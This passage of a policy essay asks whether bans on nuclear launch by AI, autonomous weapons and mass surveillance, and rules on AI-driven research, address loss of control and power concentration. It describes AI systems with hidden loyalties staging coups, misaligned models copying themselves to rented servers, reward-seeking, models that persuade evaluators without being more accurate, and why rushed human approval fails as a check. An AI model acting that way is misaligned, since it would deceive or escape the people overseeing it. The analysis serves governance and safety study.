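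Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026). He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building.

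A use rule could enforce Amodei's distinction fairly easily. A country could forbid AI systems from holding public office or having the final say over a law, and all these executives could support the ban. But passive loss of control comes mostly from AI completing tasks, which none of them proposes to forbid, and the city never let AI govern it. Anthropic said that Claude had already written more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). A company in that position might find it hard to go back to writing code by hand, whatever its leaders think about surrendering free will to AI.

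Amodei did say that one task, building the next generation of AI, should stay under meaningful human supervision. He warned that if AI did this with too much autonomy, its capabilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. Limiting that use of AI would address loss of control much more directly than limiting its use in weapons.

### The last step before launch

American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a rule that only a person may order a launch covers just the final step. Before that, someone has to decide whether the sensors show an attack, how certain that is, what the options are and how many minutes remain. If AI does this work, a president may have to choose among options it wrote, relying on its estimates of the probability of an attack and the time left. The state would still have obeyed the rule, because a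 person gave the order.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and that strict definitions of autonomous weapons may exclude such systems. Command systems already in service include Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel. The risks they list include commanders deferring to faulty advice. They find labels such as "human-in-the-loop" too vague and instead want extra oversight of any AI that contributes to or advises on decisions about lethal force and also brings AI-specific risks, such as unpredictable escalation.

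The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on an AI system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no more accurate. If such a system advised a commander, the commander's approval would be a poor check on its advice.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence about what advice a model might give. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

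On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had chosen it.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

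GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The 95% figure seems to count every action above a certain level of escalation, including threats that rank higher than a limited strike, so the share of games in which a model actually used a nuclear weapon may be lower. The study covered only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots from the others, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. He calls the set-up deliberately artificial. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, which comes close to encouraging it to attack.

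No humans played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. More importantly for a launch rule, his models played leaders rather than advisers, and he notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how likely a war is.

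They do suggest checking whether an AI adviser ever recommends concessions, because a leader may not notice that the option is missing. They also suggest testing the adviser under time pressure, because a model that seems restrained without it may recommend a strike when time is short, as it would be if missiles were on their way.

### Half a minute for each decision

Human approval also becomes a weaker check as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an AI system at an early-warning centre classifies objects on radar, and an officer has to approve each classification before it goes to the commanders. If the system produces 1,000 classifications in an eight-hour shift, an officer working without a break has 28.8 seconds for each one.

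If a proper check takes four minutes, the officer can do 120 in a shift and has to approve the other 880 cases unchecked. Checking them all would take nine officers. If the system makes one mistake per shift and the officer chooses at random which cases to check, the officer has a 12% chance of catching it. On a typical day the officer finds nothing wrong, which makes it tempting to check even fewer.

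Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve everything a system does, either the person will start approving things without properly checking them or a less safe competitor will win. They prefer systems that call in a person only when something is uncertain or risky. If the radar system referred only its 50 hardest cases, the officer would have more than nine minutes for each. But the system would decide which cases the officer sees, and the officer would never see the mistakes it was confident about.

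A launch order is a single decision, so a president can give it full attention for as long as the warning time allows. But the quality of that decision still depends on the many classifications made before it.

### What the launch rule secures

Keeping launch authority with people prevents one catastrophe: a machine starting a nuclear war that no person chose. The cause might be a software fault, a misread radar signal or a goal that nobody intended, and the rule works against all three without progress on alignment. It does not restrict civilian uses of AI, such as those in hospitals and software companies.

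Keeping AI away from launch decisions also keeps human fear in the process. Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models, which reason about nuclear war in the abstract, may lack anything like it. A frightened president can refuse to act on a confident recommendation if refusing is a real option and there is time to consider it.

This protection is weaker if all the evidence has passed through the same AI system. A state could strengthen it by requiring at least one source of warning that does not rely on AI, and by having human staff prepare the case for waiting. These measures would make it easier for a president to recognise a false alarm, but they would not help the city draft its own budget or stop a system from renting more servers.

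## Do limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons prevent power concentration?

Bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance do more about power concentration than about the other two risks. Anyone who wants to hold a country by force needs weapons and needs to know who is plotting against them, whereas a misaligned program trying to keep running on rented servers needs neither. The criticism that limits on particular uses leave AI's central risks unaddressed is therefore weakest for power concentration.

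Until now, rulers have had to rely on other people for both force and information, and those people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and it was over about six hours after it began. Surveillance has needed people too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers.

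Officials and workers have a weaker version of the same power. They can stall, leak, strike or quit, so a government that depends on them has to keep enough of them on its side. AI that could do their jobs would remove that dependence.

### How a few people could take over

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that once AI is more capable than people across the board, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. They give three reasons: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build hidden loyalties into these systems, and a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves. Filan (2025) discusses the paper with its lead author in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

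A fairer test of limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons assumes that people obey them until someone attempts a coup, rather than that everyone always obeys the law. Seizing power by force is already illegal, so the second assumption would rule out the coup itself. An army that has obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons for ten years has none for a plotter to take over, and he cannot buy a fleet of them overnight.

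Suppose a president needs 50,000 troops to hold the capital. If armed robots replaced the troops and each operator supervised 100 of them, 500 operators would be enough. If the robots also chose their own targets, the president might need only the few people who control the command system. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would keep the 500 operators, any of whom could refuse. That is much better than a handful, but it is only 1% of the number who could have refused before. A rule that also limited how many armed robots one person may direct would keep more people in a position to refuse.

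A surveillance ban would also protect these operators, because a president who cannot read everyone's messages would find it harder to learn which ones plan to refuse. But neither ban covers AI that does the work of civil servants. Such systems could draft detention orders, freeze opponents' bank accounts and keep the ministries running through a walkout.

Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup for whoever ran the AI project. In effect, someone at the developer has misaligned the system on purpose. A weapons ban would help even if nobody discovered the loyalty, because the robots would not be in service. It would not help if the software that relays orders to human troops had the hidden loyalty, since that software could delay some messages and invent others. A secretly loyal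 model that helped train its successors might also pass the loyalty on. Catching that requires inspecting how developers train their models, which is a developer duty.

Bans on particular uses do least to prevent a small group from gaining power through exclusive access to AI. The leaders of an AI company, or the officials who oversee it, could reserve the strongest model for internal deployment and use it to plan strategy, sway opinion, hack rivals and design weapons. A ban on producing autonomous weapons as well as using them would block the weapons design. The other tasks are ordinary work for a general-purpose model until someone uses them for criminal ends, and by then the group may be too far ahead to stop.

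How much the two bans would help also depends on the form the attempt takes:

| Form of the attempt | Weapons ban kept until then | Surveillance ban kept until then |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters take over the state's army | They still need soldiers or operators to obey them | They cannot easily identify who will resist |
| A private group builds its own force | Its factory is illegal from the start, so police can act early | Little effect |
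| An elected leader dismantles the checks on his power over several years | Little effect until he needs force | He loses a tool against opponents, but keeps propaganda and friendly courts |

These arguments are about systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has staged a coup with AI, and replacing an army would take enormous numbers of reliable robots as well as sophisticated software. Coups are also very rare in rich democracies, but partly because so many people would have to cooperate. The historical record is less reassuring if their cooperation is no longer needed.

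Most of the remedies that Davidson and his co-authors propose apply to developers. They want AI projects to audit their models for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A government that followed this advice would combine limits on use with duties for developers. It would need both, since it would rely on audits to find hidden loyalties and on a weapons ban to stop an openly loyal army.

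### Power without a forbidden use

A small group could also gain lasting power without a coup if people lose the influence that comes from being needed, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their people because they don't depend on educated, productive taxpayers for money. Drago and Laine expect states and companies everywhere to neglect people for the same reason once AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people can.

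Some rough figures show how this would weaken workers. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on workers' pay and spending. A month-long general strike that stops those payments costs it $6.7 billion, or almost 7% of its yearly revenue. Twenty years later, its revenue has doubled to $200 billion, with AI companies paying $180 billion and workers $20 billion. The same strike now costs it $1.7 billion, less than 1% of its revenue. This change has happened without anyone breaking a law or spying on people.

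Economists' standard answer to the claim that people will become economically useless is comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to hire someone for a task you could do better yourself if your time is worth more elsewhere. Noah Smith made this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a year before Drago and Laine published. If an hour on a powerful computer can earn $1,000 designing drugs, or do $50 worth of bookkeeping that a person could also do in an hour, nobody will use the computer for bookkeeping while such computers are scarce. So the bookkeeper keeps a job however good AI is at bookkeeping.

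The argument is sound, and it applies to bargaining power as well as pay, since an employer who replaced striking bookkeepers would have to take computers away from more valuable work. But it depends on computing staying scarce. If companies build so many computers that an extra hour of computing costs $2, the bookkeeper cannot charge much more than $2 either. The argument is also less reassuring when the employer is a ruler choosing between soldiers and machines, because he may pay much more than the usual price for machines that never refuse an order.

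A country may remain democratic even if AI's economic effects are bad. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it struck oil, and it has remained a democracy. Drago and Laine want countries to prepare in a similar way, by spreading AI's benefits widely and bringing institutions closer to ordinary people. A ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons could give countries time to do this by making it harder to suppress protest, but it would not give anyone a share of the income from AI.

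### Four founders and a trust

Corporate control is the most ordinary way for a few people to gain power over advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) announced the close of its public offering on 20 November. It had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, but the buyers got almost no say in how the company is run.

Anthropic's listing documents describe five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Fortune). A company owned by seven co-founders holds the single Class F share. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, so the seven would win those votes even if every other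 shareholder opposed them.

A majority of the seven directs the share, so four people can decide these votes. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. By Lichtenberg's figures, they together own about a tenth of the company, and the gifts would reduce that to about 2% without reducing their control of the share's votes. That control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

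The founders' share decides only three of the seven board seats, however, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake, appoints and removes the other four directors. The trustees choose their own successors and currently include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

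Anthropic's employees also have some say over who sits on its board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, explains that this applies to one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. She is also one of the seven founders. So if the director in that seat sided with the founders' three directors, the employees could keep that majority of four in place against the trust's wishes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

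Anthropic's founders still control only a company, and they answer to courts, regulators, customers and competitors. Arrangements like theirs are common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. There is also a good case for limiting investors' control, since a board that answered to them might find it harder to hold back a profitable but dangerous model. But Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who would make that decision. OpenAI's rules are more explicit. They let a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

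A company's voting structure would matter far more if the company pulled well ahead of its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If such a plan worked for only one company, whoever controlled its board would control the world's strongest systems. Bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons don't restrict how a company allots its votes or uses its own models for research. They would still protect people by limiting how the winners could use force against them, but they wouldn't protect against the influence that comes from owning what everyone else depends on. Capping capability could also concentrate power, because whoever enforced the cap could end up with the strongest systems.

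### The exempt

A ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons is hard to enforce when the person with the most to gain by breaking it also commands the police who are supposed to enforce it. A president determined to stay in office may be able to appoint judges and the heads of the army and the security service, and can classify evidence that the ban was broken.

Sometimes such people do not have to break the rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts live face recognition by police in public places. But Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

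The exclusion can also cover a system first used for civilian or police purposes. Suppose a city's police buy face-recognition software and use it to find missing children under the Act's rules. If the intelligence service then runs the same software on the same cameras for national security, that use falls outside the Act. Recital 24 of the Act, quoted by the data protection firm DATUREX, states this for any system sold for civilian or police purposes. A recital only guides how courts read the law, but this one leaves little doubt about the lawmakers' intent.

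The lawmakers exempted national security because EU member states have largely kept control of it, and by its own terms the Act does not affect their powers over it. National constitutions and human rights law still apply to security services, and some countries may control theirs tightly. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, other laws could limit the exception and a future court ruling might narrow it, but national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The exception gives a government that wants to watch a protest movement an incentive to call it a threat to national security.

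Even if everyone obeyed the AI Act, much of the danger would remain, because the bodies best able to help a leader stay in power are often exempt. This flaw comes from how the Act divides responsibility, and other use rules need not share it. A country could write a ban that covered its own army and intelligence service, but powerful users resist such limits, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

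### Knowing when to refuse

Even if a president can ignore a ban, it may help the people around him stop him. A soldier who refuses an order alone will probably go to prison, but if enough others also refuse, the order fails and they are all much safer. So each soldier has to guess what the others will do.

In a hypothetical coup, any four of ten commanders could stop the president by refusing to move their troops. All ten dislike what he is doing, but they disagree about when he will have gone too far. One would refuse on Monday, two more on Wednesday and the others on Friday, by which time the president would have arrested the first three. If they all know a rule that he plainly breaks on Monday, they have a reason to refuse on the same day, even though they are no braver, because each knows what the others are probably thinking.

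The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can better police a government's compliance with its constitution when they agree in advance on what counts as a violation. South Korea's constitution has such a rule, requiring the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Once 190 lawmakers had voted to lift it, soldiers, officials and the public could all see that the president had no legal basis for continuing it.

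A ban on weapons that pick their own targets could work in the same way. An engineer told to remove the step where a person confirms each target would know that the order was forbidden, and that their colleagues knew it too. A judge asked to stop the work would have a law to apply, and a journalist would not have to explain to readers why the violation mattered.

Staff can be very powerful when they act together. OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. That should worry anyone who relies on staff to restrain a leader, because OpenAI's employees used their power to bring one back. A known rule against a particular use of AI gives staff something to unite around other than a person.

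Violations of a limit on mass surveillance are harder to recognise than violations of a limit on autonomous weapons. Whether a weapon needs a person's approval to fire is a yes-or-no question, but a city can add cameras and connect databases for years without taking any single step that everyone would recognise as the violation. Exemptions add to the difficulty, because a technician asked to search for a face may be unable to tell whether the request comes from a police inquiry, which the law restricts, or from a security operation, which it does not. Lawmakers could make it easier for technicians to refuse by banning something specific, such as searching for everyone who attended a protest, and by applying the ban to every agency.

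The signal also works only if someone receives it. If machines have already replaced the commanders and technicians, nobody is left to recognize and refuse an illegal order, unless developers have built the machines to do so. A weapons ban is unusual among laws because obeying it keeps in place some of the people who could later enforce it. The ban has to come before machines replace those people, because a president who already has an army of loyal machines can repeal it.

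## Can a use rule be written to cover the general risks?

A use rule can apply to AI developers as well as their customers. A developer that has a model write training code for its successor is using that model, just as an army uses a model that picks targets. Lawmakers could forbid a company to let a model design its successor, copy itself to new servers or work with nobody watching. Such a rule would apply during internal deployment, unlike the bans on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI launch authority, which all concern what customers do.

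The most important of these uses is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system creates a better AI system, which creates a better one still. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are starting to pursue it, and argues that there is no clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 18 of the interviews included the worry that it would amplify all the other risks. If they are right, a rule on this one use could do more to reduce the general risks than a long list of bans on applications.

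### When chlorine is a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a rule that governs general-purpose substances such as chlorine by their intended use. Armies have killed people with chlorine, but the negotiators could not ban it because waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A list of banned poisons would also have missed any invented later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes prohibition the default. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the definition is this broad so that it covers known,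 unknown and future chemicals.

Suppose an army runs the waterworks in a garrison town. It treats 20,000 cubic metres of water a day with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre, which takes 40 kilograms a day, or about 15 tonnes a year. A store of 20 tonnes fits that purpose, but the army would have to explain a store of 300 tonnes, which would last 20 years. Any amount of chlorine that soldiers release to kill people is a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in connection with an attack on Douma, Syria.

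The type of chemical matters as well as the quantity. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but according to the U.S. government analysis, police could not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners.

The convention does include lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they exist to guide inspections. The OPCW, which carries out those inspections, makes clear in the text it publishes with the schedules that they do not define chemical weapons (OPCW, 2019). A new nerve agent made for war is therefore illegal from the start, even if no schedule lists it.

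### Type and quantity for a model

Nobody can list the uses of general-purpose AI in advance. A rule that required developers to show that their work fitted a permitted purpose would help with this problem, because lawmakers would not have to foresee every dangerous project.

For AI, the "type" could be a model's abilities, but these are weak evidence of its purpose. Nerve gas has very few peaceful uses, whereas a model that can do AI research can also do a hospital's accounts. The permissions a company gives the model are better evidence, because a model that keeps accounts does not need permission to start training runs.

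The best candidate for "quantity" is computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the convention as a model for AI because chemical plants, like data centres, can be used for both good and catastrophic ends. Suppose a company with 100,000 AI chips tells inspectors that it uses AI agents only to fix bugs in its training software, a job that needs about 1,000 chips. The inspectors find the agents using 31,000, mostly to run training experiments that the agents designed themselves. Like the 300 tonnes of chlorine, that amount does not fit the stated purpose.

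The inspectors could not have learned this from the size of the data centre, because the same chips could have been used to answer customers' questions. They would need records of what each group of chips was doing. They would also have to keep revising how much computing power they considered suspicious, because a tonne of chlorine will be just as poisonous in ten years, but better methods let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

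Purpose is a bigger problem. The convention can permit a category as loose as "other peaceful purposes" because what it forbids is fairly narrow, but making AI more capable is an AI company's ordinary business. A developer whose model turns out misaligned also didn't intend that, so it would pass a test of intentions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which is about military AI, proposes that the law consider a system's foreseeable effects as well as its intended use. That would help somewhat, because after the experiments on OpenAI's o3, a developer could hardly call reward-seeking unforeseeable. However, the developer might still fail to find it in its own model.

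### The Global Call's two lists

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known attempt to get governments to agree on prohibitions that include developers' conduct. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. More than 90 organisations have signed too, among them the Chinese developer Z.ai. But the campaign endorses no specific red line, so by signing, they supported having red lines and not any of the examples the campaign gives.

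Six of the examples concern uses: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI that passes for human, children's safety and the manipulation of large populations. The other four concern behaviours: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or improve themselves, and systems that people cannot shut down.

The self-improvement example is closest to the general risks. It would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. Read literally, this is a capability limit, because a company would break the rule by building such a system even if it never let the system do either.

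The wording comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote it as saying that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. Field and colleagues quote it without the words "be able to". Including those words greatly expands what a company has to know, from what its model did to what it could do.

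The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months. They report that the same six domains came up independently at every one:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agreement, but the six workshops were not fully independent, because the same campaign convened them all. The grouping of risks also varies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the December 2025 London workshop of 76 experts from 16 countries. It lists seven domains, merging manipulation with children's safety and adding critical infrastructure and human rights. Neither list includes power concentration as a domain, though the London experts discussed political surveillance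 and AI with secret loyalties.

Some of the London proposals would restrict what developers do. Participants discussed a ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time, and rules to keep advanced models away from the hardware they run on and from large financial or cloud services. The ban on real-time updating is fairly precise but would miss most of the danger, because a model that helps train a separate successor never changes its own weights.

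The Global Call asked for an international agreement to be operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, the UN's secretary-general was urging countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### A one-sentence rule

A use rule on AI research could be as short as the rule on nuclear launch:

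*Nobody may use AI to develop more capable AI without human approval.*

This rule would do more against misalignment than any ban on weapons or surveillance. A misaligned model could not quietly shape its successor, because a person would have to approve its work first, though approval helps only if that person can see what is wrong. But the rule would not stop the first model from becoming misaligned, because an unwanted aim can form during a training run that people designed and approved at every step.

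The rule helps most against active loss of control, since it would let people pause before each new generation of AI. In 17 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. But a system could escape without improving itself, by copying itself onto rented servers, which is why the IDAIS statement also covers copying. The rule would not protect the city that hands its services to AI over fifteen years, because existing models could do that work.

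The drafted rule is weakest against power concentration, because the people who might abuse a lead in AI are often the ones who would give the approval. Suppose automated research lets one company advance three times as fast as its rivals. After a year, its lead has grown by two years of progress at their pace. A rule that kept research at its old speed would prevent this, but the drafted rule lets the company's chief executive approve the faster research.

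Lawmakers could require approval from someone outside the company. If that person is a government official, the government could refuse approval to every company except the one that works for its army. Requiring approval from both a regulator and a body that the government does not control would make this harder, but it would also make the rule longer.

### What counts as developing?

One way a company could try to get around the rule is to dispute what "develop" means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that recursive improvement can happen across a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated graders and computers, not only through one AI rewriting itself. A rule therefore has to specify how much of the work people must do, and which parts.

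Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show how much depends on this choice. In August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's research and development, and it "led" 26%. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

| What "use AI to develop" could mean | Share of Anthropic's R&D, August 2026 | Likely effect of the rule |
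|---|---|---|
| AI works on it as at least a collaborator | More than 90% | Requests pile up and people approve them unread |
| AI leads the work | 26% | None, because a person already approves the result |
| AI does it all, with nobody supervising | No figure | The company avoids the rule by appointing a supervisor |

The middle row is the most worrying because a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and obey the rule without changing anything.

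The term "more capable" is also open to abuse. Suppose the rule applied only to improvements of at least 10% on some agreed test. Ten improvements of 5% each would make a system 63% better (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63) without triggering the rule. According to The Future Society, participants at the London workshop noted that AI was already helping to train and improve other AI systems, and that self-improvement is so continuous that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

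### What counts as approval?

Approval has the same weakness here as at the early-warning centre, where an officer had half a minute to check each radar classification. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The proposed remedy is the *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team can explain a key aspect, work on that piece stops until somebody can. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything.

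Auditors would need to examine only a sample. Suppose a company makes 500 changes to its training methods in a month and the auditors choose ten at random. If nobody understands a fifth of the changes, the auditors have an 89% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if there is only one such change, the chance is 2%. The audits are therefore much better at finding a company that has stopped paying attention than a single act of sabotage.

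They also have a gap on misalignment. Bodkin and colleagues would not expect researchers to explain what happens inside a model or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do that well. This is reasonable, since everyone would fail a stricter test. But a team could then explain perfectly how it trained a model and still not know that the model had learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly.

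### Who could check?

One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules. From outside a data centre, an unapproved research project may look like ordinary work. Inspectors would need to be inside the company or have reliable records from the businesses that supply its computing power. The London workshop suggested making those suppliers log large AI workloads.

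Without such checks, even a company that wants to obey the rule may break it. Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A company that waits for approval while a rival secretly goes ahead may lose its position in the industry, so its willingness to wait depends partly on whether it can tell what the rival is doing.

Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Lifland and co-authors (2026) that would be easier to check. It would cap the computing power used for research on new capabilities and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. If the wait were six months and a company finished a new model every three months, its research would always depend on models about two generations old. An inspector would have to know which model the company used and when it finished that model, but would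 not have to decide whether anyone's approval was meaningful.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea. Some feared that a limit would block useful work if it came too early and be useless if it came too late. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research has been automated. The worry about acting too early is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI now leads a quarter of the research at one of the largest developers. But reporting requirements alone would leave each company free to continue, whatever its reports revealed.

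### Is it still a use rule?

The drafted sentence allows an AI system any level of capability as long as a person approves the work, so on paper it is a use rule for developers. That keeps it close to what lawmakers already do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions in the jurisdictions surveyed target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do.

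Whether the rule stays a use rule in practice depends on the people who give the approvals. If they always say yes, it is a light duty on developers and might add little to California's SB 53 or the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models. If they usually say no, companies can still improve their models with human researchers alone, though more slowly. But if human researchers can no longer build a leading model without AI's help, refusing approval stops progress, and the rule becomes a capability limit. Anthropic's figures suggest that the industry is moving toward that dependence on AI.

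Governments that want a capability limit could propose one openly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, openly proposes limits meant to keep AI development well clear of superintelligence. A capability limit presented as a rule about paperwork might be easier to sign, but a government that later discovered what it had agreed to would have a grievance and perhaps a reason to leave the agreement.

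The drafted rule is about as short as the one on nuclear launch, but violations would be harder to recognise and condemn. Whether a person ordered a launch is a yes-or-no question, while meaningful approval of a month of AI research is a matter of degree. A company accused of breaking the rule could usually show that someone had signed off on the research.

Breaches of narrower rules would be easier to recognise. A company could promise never to start a large training run without a named person's approval, and never to use a new model for research before its waiting period ended. Staff could spot a breach of either promise as easily as a breach of the ban on weapons that pick their own targets. But precise rules cover less of what people are worried about. One of the researchers told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of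 runaway self-improvement. For example, a company could keep both promises while older models did nearly all of its research.

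## Do use norms hold when a powerful user objects?

A clear use rule can still fail if the most important user refuses to accept it. Three events in 2026 tested the claim that limits on use are the ones powerful states will accept. Anthropic tried to hold the American military to two limits on its use of Claude. Diplomats in Geneva tried to start negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The presidents of the United States and China discussed keeping people involved in military decisions.

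The arguments in these cases were mostly about whether anyone else could bind a powerful state. No such state openly argued for letting machines decide whom to kill.

### Two exceptions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military have always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon accepted both limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

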